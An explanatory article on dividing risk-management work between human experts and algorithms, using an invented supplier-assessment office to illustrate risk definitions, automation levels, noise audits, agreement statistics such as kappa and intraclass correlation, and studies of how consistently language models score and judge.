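# Human oversight of semi-automated risk management: dividing the work between experts and algorithms

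## What semi-automated risk management is

Risk management means finding out what could go wrong, judging how likely and how bad it would be, and deciding what to do about it. Banks do this for borrowers, customs services for cargo, and purchasing departments for suppliers. The process is semi-automated when an algorithm does some of the steps and a person does, checks or decides others. The algorithm usually produces a risk score, a number that estimates how likely or how severe a harm is in a given case. People use their judgement where there is little data, and they are accountable for what happens next.

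The calculations from here on use one invented example. An office with five analysts and one scoring model assesses 1,000 suppliers a year for a manufacturer. Each year 50 of them fail seriously, say by going bankrupt in mid-contract or shipping unsafe parts. The model estimates each supplier's probability of serious failure within the year. For 600 suppliers that probability is below 1% and averages 0.5%, so about 3 of them should fail (600 × 0.005). The other 400 have probabilities above 1% and account for the remaining 47 expected failures, an average probability of just under 12%. These expected numbers hold only if the model's probabilities are right, and the office has to check that for itself.

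### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives a definition of risk that engineering courses still teach. It first distinguishes risk from uncertainty and hazard. An heir who does not know whether he will get one million dollars or two faces uncertainty but no risk, because he stands to lose nothing. The ocean is a hazard, or source of danger, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner.

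To analyse a risk, on their account, is to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? Each scenario $s_i$ gets a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole list of these triplets:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

Suppose the list for one supplier of the invented office has two rows: a 20% chance of a late delivery that costs £10,000, and a 1% chance of a bankruptcy that costs £200,000. In both rows, probability times cost is £2,000. Kaplan and Garrick thought the common formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* instead treats the product (the expected value) as one of several measures that an analyst can compute from the list. This seems fairer, since the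 product is useful for budgeting even though nobody can recover the two rows from it.

A risk score usually contains even less information. The invented office's model gives the probability of a single broad scenario, "serious failure", but no estimate of the damage. A supplier of paper clips and a supplier of brake parts can both score 3%, so somebody has to add what each failure would lead to.

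Critics of a well-known study of reactor accidents had objected that its list of scenarios was finite and that the danger lay in whatever the list left out. In their 1981 paper, Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a row for everything nobody had thought of and giving it a probability like any other. A model trained on past failures is little help with that row, so it falls mostly to people. Kaplan and Garrick also held that risk depends on what the observer knows. Their example was a man in Los Angeles who would have thought it safe to reach into his mailbox because he did not know people had put a rattlesnake in it. Similarly, an analyst who has just spoken to a supplier's unpaid driver faces a different risk from the one in the model's output, which is based on last year's accounts.

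This view requires a definition of probability that does not depend on a long record of similar cases. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they measured against frequency. For example, a probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have that a blindfolded draw from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 will produce 632 or lower. An analyst can use the same scale for a supplier that has no history.

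### The steps of the process

The international standard for this work, ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), lists the steps as identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating, monitoring and communicating risks. It is guidance, and organisations cannot obtain certification for following it. A third edition is in committee draft, but the 2018 text is still current.

*The Orange Book*, the UK government's risk guidance for its own departments, updated in June 2025, spells out what happens at each step:

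- Identification produces an overall picture of the risks, including those whose sources lie outside the organisation's control.
- Analysis estimates the level of each risk, from its likelihood and its consequences, on criteria that everyone shares.
- Evaluation compares that level with the risk appetite, meaning the nature and extent of the risks that the organisation is willing to take.
- Treatment is the choice and execution of a response: avoid the risk, make it less likely, soften its consequences, share it by contract, or knowingly keep it.
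- Monitoring runs before, during and after treatment, and shows whether the risk is changing and whether the controls work.

*The Orange Book* acknowledges that the sequence is less orderly in practice. For example, when monitoring turns up a missed payment, the supplier goes back to analysis.

Semi-automated systems blur the border between analysis and evaluation more easily than any other. Giving a supplier a score of 0.8% is part of analysis, while setting the threshold at 1% is part of evaluation. The data don't determine that threshold, and a manufacturer of aircraft parts might set it at 0.1%. Once the threshold is in the software, though, "below 1%" starts to look like a finding about the supplier, when it is partly a decision about how much risk to accept.

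### Four functions that an algorithm can take over

The steps say what a risk manager has to get done. They do not say which part of the thinking a machine does. For that the usual reference is Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which offers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Their model has four classes of function. With one task each from the invented office, they are:

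| Function | Task in the invented office | One possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collecting accounts, court filings and delivery records | Automatic, every night |
| Analysing information | Turning those records into a probability of failure | Automatic, by the scoring model |
| Selecting a decision | Choosing between approval, a deposit and refusal | An analyst |
| Carrying it out | Blocking or releasing orders in the purchasing system | Automatic, once the analyst has chosen |

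In this arrangement the work passes from machine to person and back to machine. One function can be automated without automating the others. The office could instead have clerks type in the records by hand and use a rule that refuses suppliers automatically.

Each function can also be automated to a different degree. *Lessons lost*, an aviation paper from the US research organisation MITRE, describes five modes. The system does nothing; it suggests and the human decides; it decides and acts with the human's agreement; it decides and acts while the human can only veto; or the human does nothing. If each of the four functions could use any of these five modes, there would be 625 arrangements, and "semi-automated" would fit all except the two in which the human or the system does everything.

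So a claim of "full autonomy" means little unless we know which function is automated. A vendor may mean that scores are produced with no human effort, while an analyst still signs every decision. The claim that "a human makes the decisions" can also mislead. Suppose the invented office shows its analysts only the 400 suppliers above 1% and approves the rest automatically. The analysts decide every case they see, but the software has approved the other 600 and determined what information the analysts get about the 400.

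The word "autonomous" also causes confusion. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) calls a system autonomous only if it can form several courses of action and select one, and automated if it follows fixed rules. By that standard, the office's approval rule is automated, not autonomous, even if no person ever looks at its output.

Parasuraman and colleagues also caution that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, an analyst who used to build a view of a supplier from the raw accounts now starts by reviewing a number produced by the system.

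### Deciding, monitoring and setting the rules

Much writing on oversight divides the human role into three types, which *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) explains with examples from clinical trials. With a "human in the loop", a researcher reviews the AI's selection of trial participants before it becomes final. With a "human on the loop", the AI processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself, while people monitor it and step in to handle reports it flags as beyond its ability. A "human in command" keeps ultimate authority over the system and its objectives.

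Their example of that last role is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects the AI's predictions of safety risks, which is hard to tell apart from being in the loop. The roles are easier to distinguish by what the person decides about. In the invented office, an analyst who approves or refuses each supplier decides cases. A supervisor who watches the stream of automatic approvals and can stop one decides about exceptions. The head of purchasing, who sets the threshold at 1% and requires a person to review every maker of brake parts whatever its score, decides about rules. An office of any size probably needs all three, and they fail in different ways. A bad call by the analyst affects one supplier, while a bad threshold affects hundreds without any single case looking wrong.

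Kandikatla and Radeljić would match the human role to the stakes, with monitoring for low-risk uses and case-by-case review for medium- and high-risk ones, partly because review causes delay. This is sensible, but monitoring is hard when risk is low because failures are rare. Among the 600 low-scoring suppliers, the supervisor is looking for about 3 failures, or one in 200 files. Whether people can do that reliably is an empirical question, and it is urgent where the law requires human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

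### Consistency, agreement, accuracy and calibration

People who say that experts or algorithms are "reliable" may mean any of four properties, and a judge can have one without the others.

Consistency means giving like cases like judgements, across experts and across occasions. If an analyst puts a supplier at 5% in March and the same unchanged file at 15% in April, she is inconsistent, whatever the supplier goes on to do. (The unwanted variation is called noise, and it can be measured.)

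Agreement is the part of consistency that concerns whether different people judge the same case the same way. When two analysts each mark the same 100 files "high" or "low" and their marks match on 80, their agreement is 80%, even if both are wrong about all 80.

Accuracy is how well judgements match what happened. An analyst who predicts failure or survival for 100 suppliers and is right about 90 has an accuracy of 90%. This percentage can be misleadingly high when the predicted event is rare. If all five analysts in the invented office labelled all 1,000 suppliers safe, they would be perfectly consistent, in complete agreement and 95% accurate, but they would miss all 50 failures.

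A forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the events happen, so that about one in ten of the cases given 10% comes true. In the invented office, the model gave the 600 low-scoring suppliers an average probability of 0.5%, which 3 failures would match. Twelve failures would suggest a true rate nearer 2%, four times the model's average. However, one year of results may not be enough to judge calibration. If suppliers fail independently of one another, 6 or more in that group would fail about one year in twelve even if the model were perfectly calibrated. Calibration alone is also not enough, because a model that gave all 1,000 suppliers a probability of 5% would be right on average but would not help the office choose which to inspect.

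### How organisations arrange the work today

The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (September 2026) shows one official way to divide the work. It covers the risks of AI systems that departments build or buy, not the use of AI to score risks, but the same division also applies there. Senior leaders set the risk appetite. A mixed team estimates likelihood from historical data, tests of the model, expert judgement and trials. The team then scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores.

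That last step multiplies the two scores, which is the product Kaplan and Garrick warned about. A rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and a near-certain but trivial event (5 × 1) both score 5. The likelihood bands are also coarse. The lowest covers everything under 5%, so it would include all 600 of the invented office's low-scoring suppliers and any others between 1% and 5%. A supplier at 0.5% would get the same likelihood score as one at 4.5%. This may do no harm for a project team with twenty risks on a spreadsheet, but an office with a model that can tell those suppliers apart would lose most of the distinctions the model makes.

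Figures on actual practice are scarcer, and the best ones for finance are ageing. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* defines semi-autonomous systems as those that make a range of decisions alone but need human oversight for "critical or ambiguous decisions". Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported from the same survey of 118 firms that only 2% of uses were fully autonomous. In the remaining 45% of uses, AI presumably gathered or analysed information and the decision was left to someone else.

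Many people who oversee these systems work with models their own firm did not build. According to Tech Monitor, outside suppliers provided 64% of the AI uses in risk and compliance, and 46% of surveyed firms said they only partly understood the AI they used.

All of this dates from 2024, before much of the recent growth in AI agents, systems that carry out chains of actions by themselves. The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still uses the 2024 adoption figure and notes that an update is under way. The new survey covers agents. In *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, Whittaker (2026) expects its results by the end of the year.

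## Measuring how consistent the experts are

An office that plans to leave some judgements to people should first find out how much those people differ on the same file. If one analyst gives a supplier a 4% chance of failing and another gives it 20%, the decision depends partly on which analyst gets the file. The office can measure this variation, called noise, without waiting for results, which is useful because a supplier may take a year to fail and most never do. The book *Noise* compares it to a bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time you step on it. You can tell that the scale is noisy without knowing what you weigh.

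### Running a noise audit

A noise audit gives the same cases to several experts and measures the spread of their answers. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe the method in their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021). The invented office could run one like this:

1. Choose realistic cases. The office takes 30 past files, some easy and some hard, and changes the names and dates so that nobody recognises them.
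2. Have all five analysts judge every file alone, in the same unit, here the probability of serious failure within a year.
3. Repeat some cases in disguise. Ten of the 30 files come back three weeks later with a new supplier name and the pages in a different order.
4. Compute the spread between analysts on each file, and between each analyst's first and second reading of the repeated files.

That makes 40 readings per analyst and 200 in all. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* advises running the study anonymously, because it examines the organisation rather than individual judges. Giving each analyst a code is enough to match their repeat readings. It also helps if the people being audited write the cases. Kahneman told the economist Steve Levitt in a 2021 interview that staff at one insurer had done this and accepted the results because the audit was their own.

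Organisations find the second step hardest to accept. In the same interview, Kahneman described a university where the first reader of each applicant's essay wrote a grade on the front page before passing it to the next reader. A psychologist suggested writing the grade on the back, where the next reader wouldn't see it. The staff replied that they used to do that, "but there was so much disagreement". The office should also hide the model's risk score during the audit, because seeing it can change how much analysts agree.

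### How noise adds to error

Suppose $n$ analysts give estimates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with average $\bar{x}$, and the true value is $t$. Bias is the average error, $\bar{x} - t$. Noise is the standard deviation of the errors. The mean squared error (MSE) then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - t)^2 = (\bar{x}-t)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j-\bar{x})^2 = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

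Suppose that suppliers of a certain kind fail 10% of the time. The five analysts in the invented office read the file of one such supplier and estimate its chance of failure at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20%. Their average is 12%, so the bias is 2 percentage points. Their distances from that average are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the squares of these average 32, which is the noise variance. The noise is the square root of that, about 5.7 points. Measured against the true 10%, the errors are −6, −2, 2, 6 and 10, and their squares average 36, which equals the squared bias (4) plus the noise variance (32), as the equation requires.

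Removing the bias completely would reduce the error only from 36 to 32. Halving the noise would reduce it to 12. If the analysts had estimated 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16%, for example, the noise variance would have been 8 instead of 32, and the squared bias would still have been 4. The office could also average the five estimates, which would leave only the squared bias, but five people would have to read every file.

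Choosing to square the errors means treating errors in both directions as equally bad, and one error of 10 points as bad as twenty-five errors of 2 points. Levitt pressed Kahneman on this. He said he would not much mind a prison sentence of three or seven years instead of five if the sentences were right on average, though he accepted that an insurer loses money whether its figure is too high or too low. Kahneman answered that fairness requires similar sentences for similar crimes. An office assessing suppliers is closer to the insurer, and it can look at its own decisions to see whether the noise matters. If it refuses suppliers above 15%, two of the five analysts would refuse this one and three would approve it. If it only asks whether a supplier is above 1%, all five agree.

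Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise further into level noise and pattern noise. Level noise comes from differences in the analysts' average judgments, as when one is more pessimistic than another. Pattern noise arises when analysts react differently to particular cases. It includes occasion noise, which is variation within one person from fatigue, mood or the order of the files. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies their book to radiotherapy, gives the formula system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

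Two analysts and two files from the invented office are enough to show the arithmetic:

| | Exporter | Start-up | Analyst's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Analyst B | 14% | 10% | 12% |
| File's average | 10% | 12% | 11% |

The analysts' averages are 10% for A and 12% for B, each 1 point from the overall average of 11%, so the level variance is 1. If level were the only difference, A would be 1 point below each file's average and B 1 point above it. A would then estimate 9% for the exporter and 11% for the start-up, and B would estimate 11% and 13%. Each actual estimate differs from these figures by 3 points, so the pattern variance is 9 and the total is 10. Comparing only the analysts' averages would have shown just the level variance, a tenth of the total.

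The disguised repeats separate out occasion noise. If an analyst's readings of the same file have a variance of 4, then roughly 4 of the total variance of 9 is occasion noise and 5 is stable difference of opinion. Software can correct a constant gap of 2 points between two people. Analysts who consistently disagree about start-ups need to discuss them, and close cases need a second reading to reduce occasion noise. According to the Econlib review of the book, Kahneman and his co-authors consider pattern noise the largest source of noise in many systems. The reviewer, the economist Arnold Kling, thinks a lender would gain more from better data than from training its underwriters, so the office should also check whether the files with the widest spread are the ones that contain the least information.

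### Kappa and the intraclass correlation

For answers in categories, such as "high" and "low", the usual measure is Cohen's kappa. It corrects the agreement that two raters reach, $p_o$, for the agreement $p_e$ that they would reach by chance if each kept the same proportions but marked at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two analysts in the invented office mark 100 files and agree on 80. If each marks half the files "high", chance alone would give 50% agreement (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If each instead marks only 10 files "high", and never the same ones, they still agree on 80 files, all of them "low". But chance alone would now give 82% agreement (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is −0.11. Since serious risks are rare in most portfolios, plain percentage agreement will nearly always make an office's analysts look more consistent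 than they are.

When the answers are numbers on a scale, such as probabilities or marks out of 100, the usual measure is an intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between the cases:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{cases}} + \sigma^2_{\text{level}} + \sigma^2_{\text{pattern}}}$$

This version, written ICC(2,1), measures the reliability of a single rater's scores. ICC(2,*k*) measures the reliability of the average of *k* raters' scores and is higher, because averaging cancels some of the noise. Both are lower when one analyst always scores 5 points above another, a difference that doesn't affect an ordinary correlation.

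An ICC depends on the cases as well as on the experts. With a noise variance of 32, as in the invented office, a mixed set of suppliers whose true risks have a variance of 288 gives an ICC of 288/320, or 0.9. A set of similar suppliers with a variance of 8 gives 8/40, or 0.2. The second ICC is lower because the suppliers differ less, not because the analysts are less consistent.

Much recent work on AI uses a third measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) prefer it to kappa because it handles missing ratings, any number of raters, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones.

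### What audits have found

In 2016 Kahneman, Rosenfield, Gandhi and Blaser reported in *Harvard Business Review* on audits of two financial services firms. For each pair of employees who judged the same case, they divided the difference between the two figures by their average. In an example from Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise*, valuations of $600 and $1,000 differ by $400 and average $800, so the result is 50%. A firm's noise index is the average of these percentages over all pairs and cases. By Collins's account of the article, the index averaged 48% in the first firm, with a range of 34% to 62% over six kinds of decision, and 60% in the second, with a range of 46% to 70% over four kinds. Experience did not seem to reduce it. Executives had expected 5 to 10%, according to Commoncog.

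The best-known audit is of an insurance company's underwriters, the specialists who set premiums. Insurance Thought Leadership dates it to 2015 and gives the number of underwriters as 48. In an interview quoted by the Conversable Economist (2019), Kahneman explains that the cases were routine but expensive and involved insuring financial firms against fraud. The 2021 book gives the median difference between two underwriters as 55%, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) cites the book's figure for claims adjusters, 43%. Kahneman and his coauthors also asked 828 executives from various industries what difference they would expect, and the median answer was 10%.

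The cost of this inconsistency is much less certain. One of the insurer's senior executives estimated it at hundreds of millions of dollars a year for underwriting, while Kahneman told Levitt that the company thought it was probably over a billion. Both figures are guesses from inside the firm. Kahneman and Levitt were partners in the consultancy that worked with the insurer, and firms that agree to an audit may not be typical. The audits are therefore good evidence that experts can differ this much, but weaker evidence that most do.

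People also disagree with themselves. Collins cites a study in which pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and their two ratings correlated at only 0.63. In another, programmers' two estimates for the same project differed by a median of 71%.

The noise index works well for prices but badly for probabilities. For the five analysts who said 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20%, the index is 71%, worse than the insurer's. If the office had asked for the chance that the supplier survives, the same analysts would have said 96, 92, 88, 84 and 80%, and the index would be 9%. Their judgement is the same, but the index divides their differences by larger averages. An office that audits probabilities should also report the standard deviation in percentage points.

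This affects how to read *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* (Ewen, Canessa and colleagues, 2026), an audit of seven wildlife disease experts. The experts judged the risk of carrying seven kinds of pathogen to a Pacific atoll along with 20 Guam kingfishers, a species that is extinct in the wild. Ewen and colleagues computed the same kind of index and found noise between the experts, on top of substantial uncertainty in each expert's own estimates. Several questions asked for probabilities, and small probabilities push this index up. The experts also had no formal training session beforehand, which the researchers say may have affected the noise in the first round. Even so, the usual practice in this field is to rely on one expert or on a group's consensus, and either would have hidden the spread.

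### Why a formula can beat the expert it copies

A fixed formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, so it has no occasion noise, and an office that uses one formula for everybody has no level or pattern noise either. Psychologists have compared the accuracy of formulas and experts for seventy years. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians' forecasts with simple statistical ones, and the statistical forecasts were at least as accurate in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues (2000) analysed 136 such comparisons and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In many of the other studies the difference was small, so an office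 shouldn't assume that a formula will be much more accurate than its analysts.

Most of those formulas were fitted to outcomes. Lewis Goldberg (1970) fitted his only to experts' judgements. He used the judgements of 29 clinicians who had looked at the personality test profiles of 861 patients and tried to tell psychosis from neurosis. For each clinician, he fitted a linear formula that predicted that clinician's judgements. On average, the clinicians' judgements correlated with the patients' actual diagnoses at 0.28, and the formulas' predictions at 0.31.

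The lens model equation explains how a copy can beat the original. It comes from the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, and Ledyard Tucker gave it this form in 1964:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between the analyst's judgements and what happened.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between what happened and the best linear formula based on the facts in the file.
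- $R_s$ is the analyst's consistency, the correlation between her judgements and the linear formula that best predicts them.
- $G$ is the match between those two formulas. It is 1 if she weighs the facts as the best formula does.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if she knows something useful that a linear formula of the file misses.

When a formula replaces the analyst it copies, $R_s$ becomes 1 and the second term vanishes, which leaves $G R_e$. Say an analyst in the invented office has $G = 0.9$, $R_e = 0.6$, $R_s = 0.7$ and $C = 0.1$. Her achievement is 0.378 + 0.057, or about 0.44, while the formula's is 0.54. The formula loses her extra knowledge, but it gains more from removing her inconsistency. She would beat it only if $C$ were above about 0.28. That could happen if she regularly hears things that are in no file, like the analyst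 who had talked to an unpaid driver, or if she uses the facts in a way that no straight-line formula can express, which lowers $R_s$ but isn't noise.

Goldberg's gain, from 0.28 to 0.31, was small. Robyn Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) compares this with the results of other formulas for the same patients. A formula that gave every test scale the same weight, with the right sign, reached 0.34, and one fitted to the real diagnoses reached 0.46. In this case, inconsistency explains only a small part of why the best formula beat the clinicians, and poor weighting of the evidence explains more. Collins calls human inconsistency one of the main reasons simple algorithms usually do better than people, but these data support that claim only weakly.

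Equal weights are useful to an office with few past failures to learn from. The 2016 article recommends a "reasoned rule", in which the office chooses six to eight distinct variables that plainly bear on the outcome, converts each to a standard score (its distance from the average, in standard deviations), and takes the mean. For suppliers, the variables might include debt, cash, late deliveries and court claims. Someone still has to check the rule against outcomes once there are enough of them.

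When a formula is wrong, applying it consistently repeats the error. A formula that copied the average of the invented office's five analysts would give 12% every time, with a squared error of 4 instead of 36, but it would repeat the 2-point bias for every similar supplier, with no dissenting analyst to notice. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, thinks algorithms hold great promise for government agencies but warns that they can perpetuate discrimination when the inputs, or what they predict, already contain it.

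### When disagreement is principled

The error equation assumes there is one right answer. But experts sometimes differ because they disagree about what they should be measuring, and an audit will count that disagreement as noise unless someone asks them why they differ.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 answers that four language models had written to invented mental-health messages. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and likely harm. They had a detailed rubric and a 90-minute practice session, and did not know which model had written each answer. The pooled intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was 0.269. For individual factors, it ranged from 0.087 for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers" to 0.295 for "active listening". By the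 convention they used, anything below 0.40 is poor. Averaging the three raters' scores raised the pooled ICC to 0.525, which counts as "fair". The psychiatrists disagreed more on answers about suicide than on answers about attention disorders.

On boundaries, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. She gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that a colleague gave a 4. Interviews afterwards showed that she gave high marks only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Her colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Averaging their scores gives about 3, which reflects neither of their standards.

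Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and not measurement error. The evidence is convincing for boundaries but less convincing for the other factors, because each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, and without repeat ratings a stable view can't be distinguished from chance variation. The ICCs may also be low partly because the answers were alike. On boundaries, a rater who gives nearly every answer the same mark has hardly distinguished between them. With only three raters, one rater's unusual standard also has a large effect.

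They also doubt that more discussion would settle such differences, since one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. A risk office can settle them more easily. Suppose one analyst in the invented office raises the risk rating of every family firm because a single illness could stop production, and another ignores this risk because the contract allows a quick switch of supplier. The head of purchasing can decide which view the office takes, and both analysts can apply it. Until then, averaging their ratings sets a policy that nobody chose. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and sending the cases they disagree on to closer human review. Both steps are easy to add to an audit.

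### Testing the algorithm in the same way

If the invented office's scoring model is a fixed formula, it will give the same score each time it runs on the same file, so there is no need to test it that way. Its scores can still change when someone refits it on new data, so the office should run the old and new versions on the same files and count how many suppliers cross the 1% line.

A language model needs a fuller test, because it normally picks its words partly at random. The office could have the model score 50 files five times each with identical input, then score five rewordings of each file. A rewording changes something irrelevant, such as the order of the documents or the supplier's name, or replaces "paid one of 12 invoices late" with "paid 11 of 12 invoices on time". A person has to confirm that the facts stay the same. Suppose one supplier gets 8, 8, 9, 7 and 8% on the reruns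 but 8, 14, 6, 11 and 16% on the rewordings. The variance is 0.4 on the reruns and 13.6 on the rewordings, so a test with reruns alone would have passed this model.

Haldar and Hockenmaier had three openly available language models judge the same texts three times with the same prompt and settings. When the models marked summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the source article, Krippendorff's alpha across the runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8. When they picked the better of two chatbot conversations, the figures fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, and even Qwen3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. These models are no longer the strongest available, and the newer ones in the study were more consistent. The gap between the two tasks is the more lasting lesson, because it means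 that a vendor's figure for one task does not carry over to another.

Turning off the randomness makes a model give the same answer each time, but that answer is only one of those it might have given. In the same study, turning it off gave slightly lower accuracy on the summaries than a single ordinary run (79.2% against 79.4% for Qwen3), and a majority vote over three runs did better than either, at 80.6%. Turning off the randomness also doesn't make a model less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier mention this sensitivity as a known problem, but they kept their prompts fixed, so their figures don't measure it.

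Averaging has a larger effect on consistency. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded solutions to a space-mission design problem five times. The ICC was 0.748 for a single run, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.87, and 0.937 for the average of the five. The researchers still used single runs because they were comparing models over many solutions, which was reasonable for that purpose. But an office that rejects one supplier based on a single run doesn't have many results to average.

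Consistency also depends on the kind of question. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) ran one prompt eight times on the same paper and compared the wording of the answers. Similarity averaged 0.664 over 44 questions but 0.750 for those that asked what data the paper used, while answers to questions about causes varied more. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that most of 200 test items received the same verdict in at least four runs out of five, and that verdicts of disagreement were less stable than verdicts of agreement. If risk scoring behaves similarly, the office should use its reruns on the suppliers that the model flags for rejection.

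A model can give consistent scores and still be wrong, so *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) separately measures how much a model's scores vary over three identical runs and how well they agree with human ratings. The second measurement is only as reliable as the human ratings. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found enough noise in the human answers to two standard tests to change the measured performance of ChatGPT, often by a statistically significant margin. An office that grades its model against one analyst's opinions would have the same problem, and could mark the model down because the analyst judged poorly that day.

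## Dividing the work between experts and algorithms

Once an office knows how noisy its analysts and its model are, it can decide which judgements to give to each. It can split the work by step, with the model scoring every supplier while people set the tolerances and make the decisions. It can split the work by case, with the model deciding the easy cases alone and passing the hard ones to an analyst, which is called deferral. Or it can have both judge every supplier and combine their judgements, either by having the analyst weigh the model's score herself or by using a formula such as an average.

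Most offices combine these approaches. The invented office splits the work by case when it automatically clears the 600 suppliers below 1%. For the other 400, it splits the work by step, with the model calculating a probability and an analyst deciding what to do about it.

### What speaks for the algorithm and what speaks for people

An algorithm is best suited to making a judgement when there are many past outcomes to learn from and the conditions that produced them still hold. With 50 failures a year, the hypothetical office has 250 after five years, probably enough to fit a simple model and check its probabilities. But it may have no records of comparable failures for a supplier whose only factory is in a country that came under sanctions last month. The model will still score that supplier, and will give it a low risk score if last year's accounts were in order.

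A shortage of past outcomes hurts experts' judgment as well as algorithms' predictions. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agreed that experts' intuitions deserve trust only if the environment is regular and the experts have had a chance to learn its regularities. But an analyst can also phone the supplier, read the sanctions order and work out which deliveries it stops. That is a good reason to give her the rare and new events, though not to trust her first guess. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also count novel problems among the things people handle better than the most advanced AI systems, but they add that the human lead has been shrinking.

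It also makes sense to automate reversible decisions first, even if the model is equally accurate on irreversible ones. If the office wrongly approves a supplier for a trial order of paper clips, it can stop ordering the next week, and it has learned about the supplier at little expense, but stopping orders doesn't fix brake parts that are already in cars.

Finally, however accurate the model is, people have to decide how many days of delay are worth accepting to avoid one unsafe part, because no amount of data can determine the answer. They should decide this once, as a rule. Otherwise each analyst will decide it in her own way, case by case. This is the main argument for dividing the work by step.

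*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) proposes dividing work according to the type of task and the relative ability of the person and the AI. Relative ability is the harder of the two to judge without testing, and it has mattered a great deal in experiments.

### Experiments on people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. In those, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

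Hedges' *g* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, with a small correction because small samples exaggerate it:

$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes and $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose 20 analysts with a model get 70% of their files right on average, 20 analysts without it get 65%, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10 points. The raw difference is 0.5 standard deviations and *g* is 0.49. In this example, a *g* of −0.35 would be a loss of about 3.5 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Researchers can use this common unit to pool tests of accuracy, speed and writing quality, but a medium gain in speed may not be worth as much to an office as a medium gain in accuracy.

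The confidence intervals describe the uncertainty about the average effect, but the effects themselves vary far more. *I*², the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain, was 92.9% for the comparison with people alone and 93.8% for the comparison with the better of the two. An office therefore can't predict its own gain or loss from the average. The −0.35 also depends on knowing which of the two is better. Researchers learn that from the experiment itself, and choosing the better one afterwards slightly overstates the baseline's performance when the two are close.

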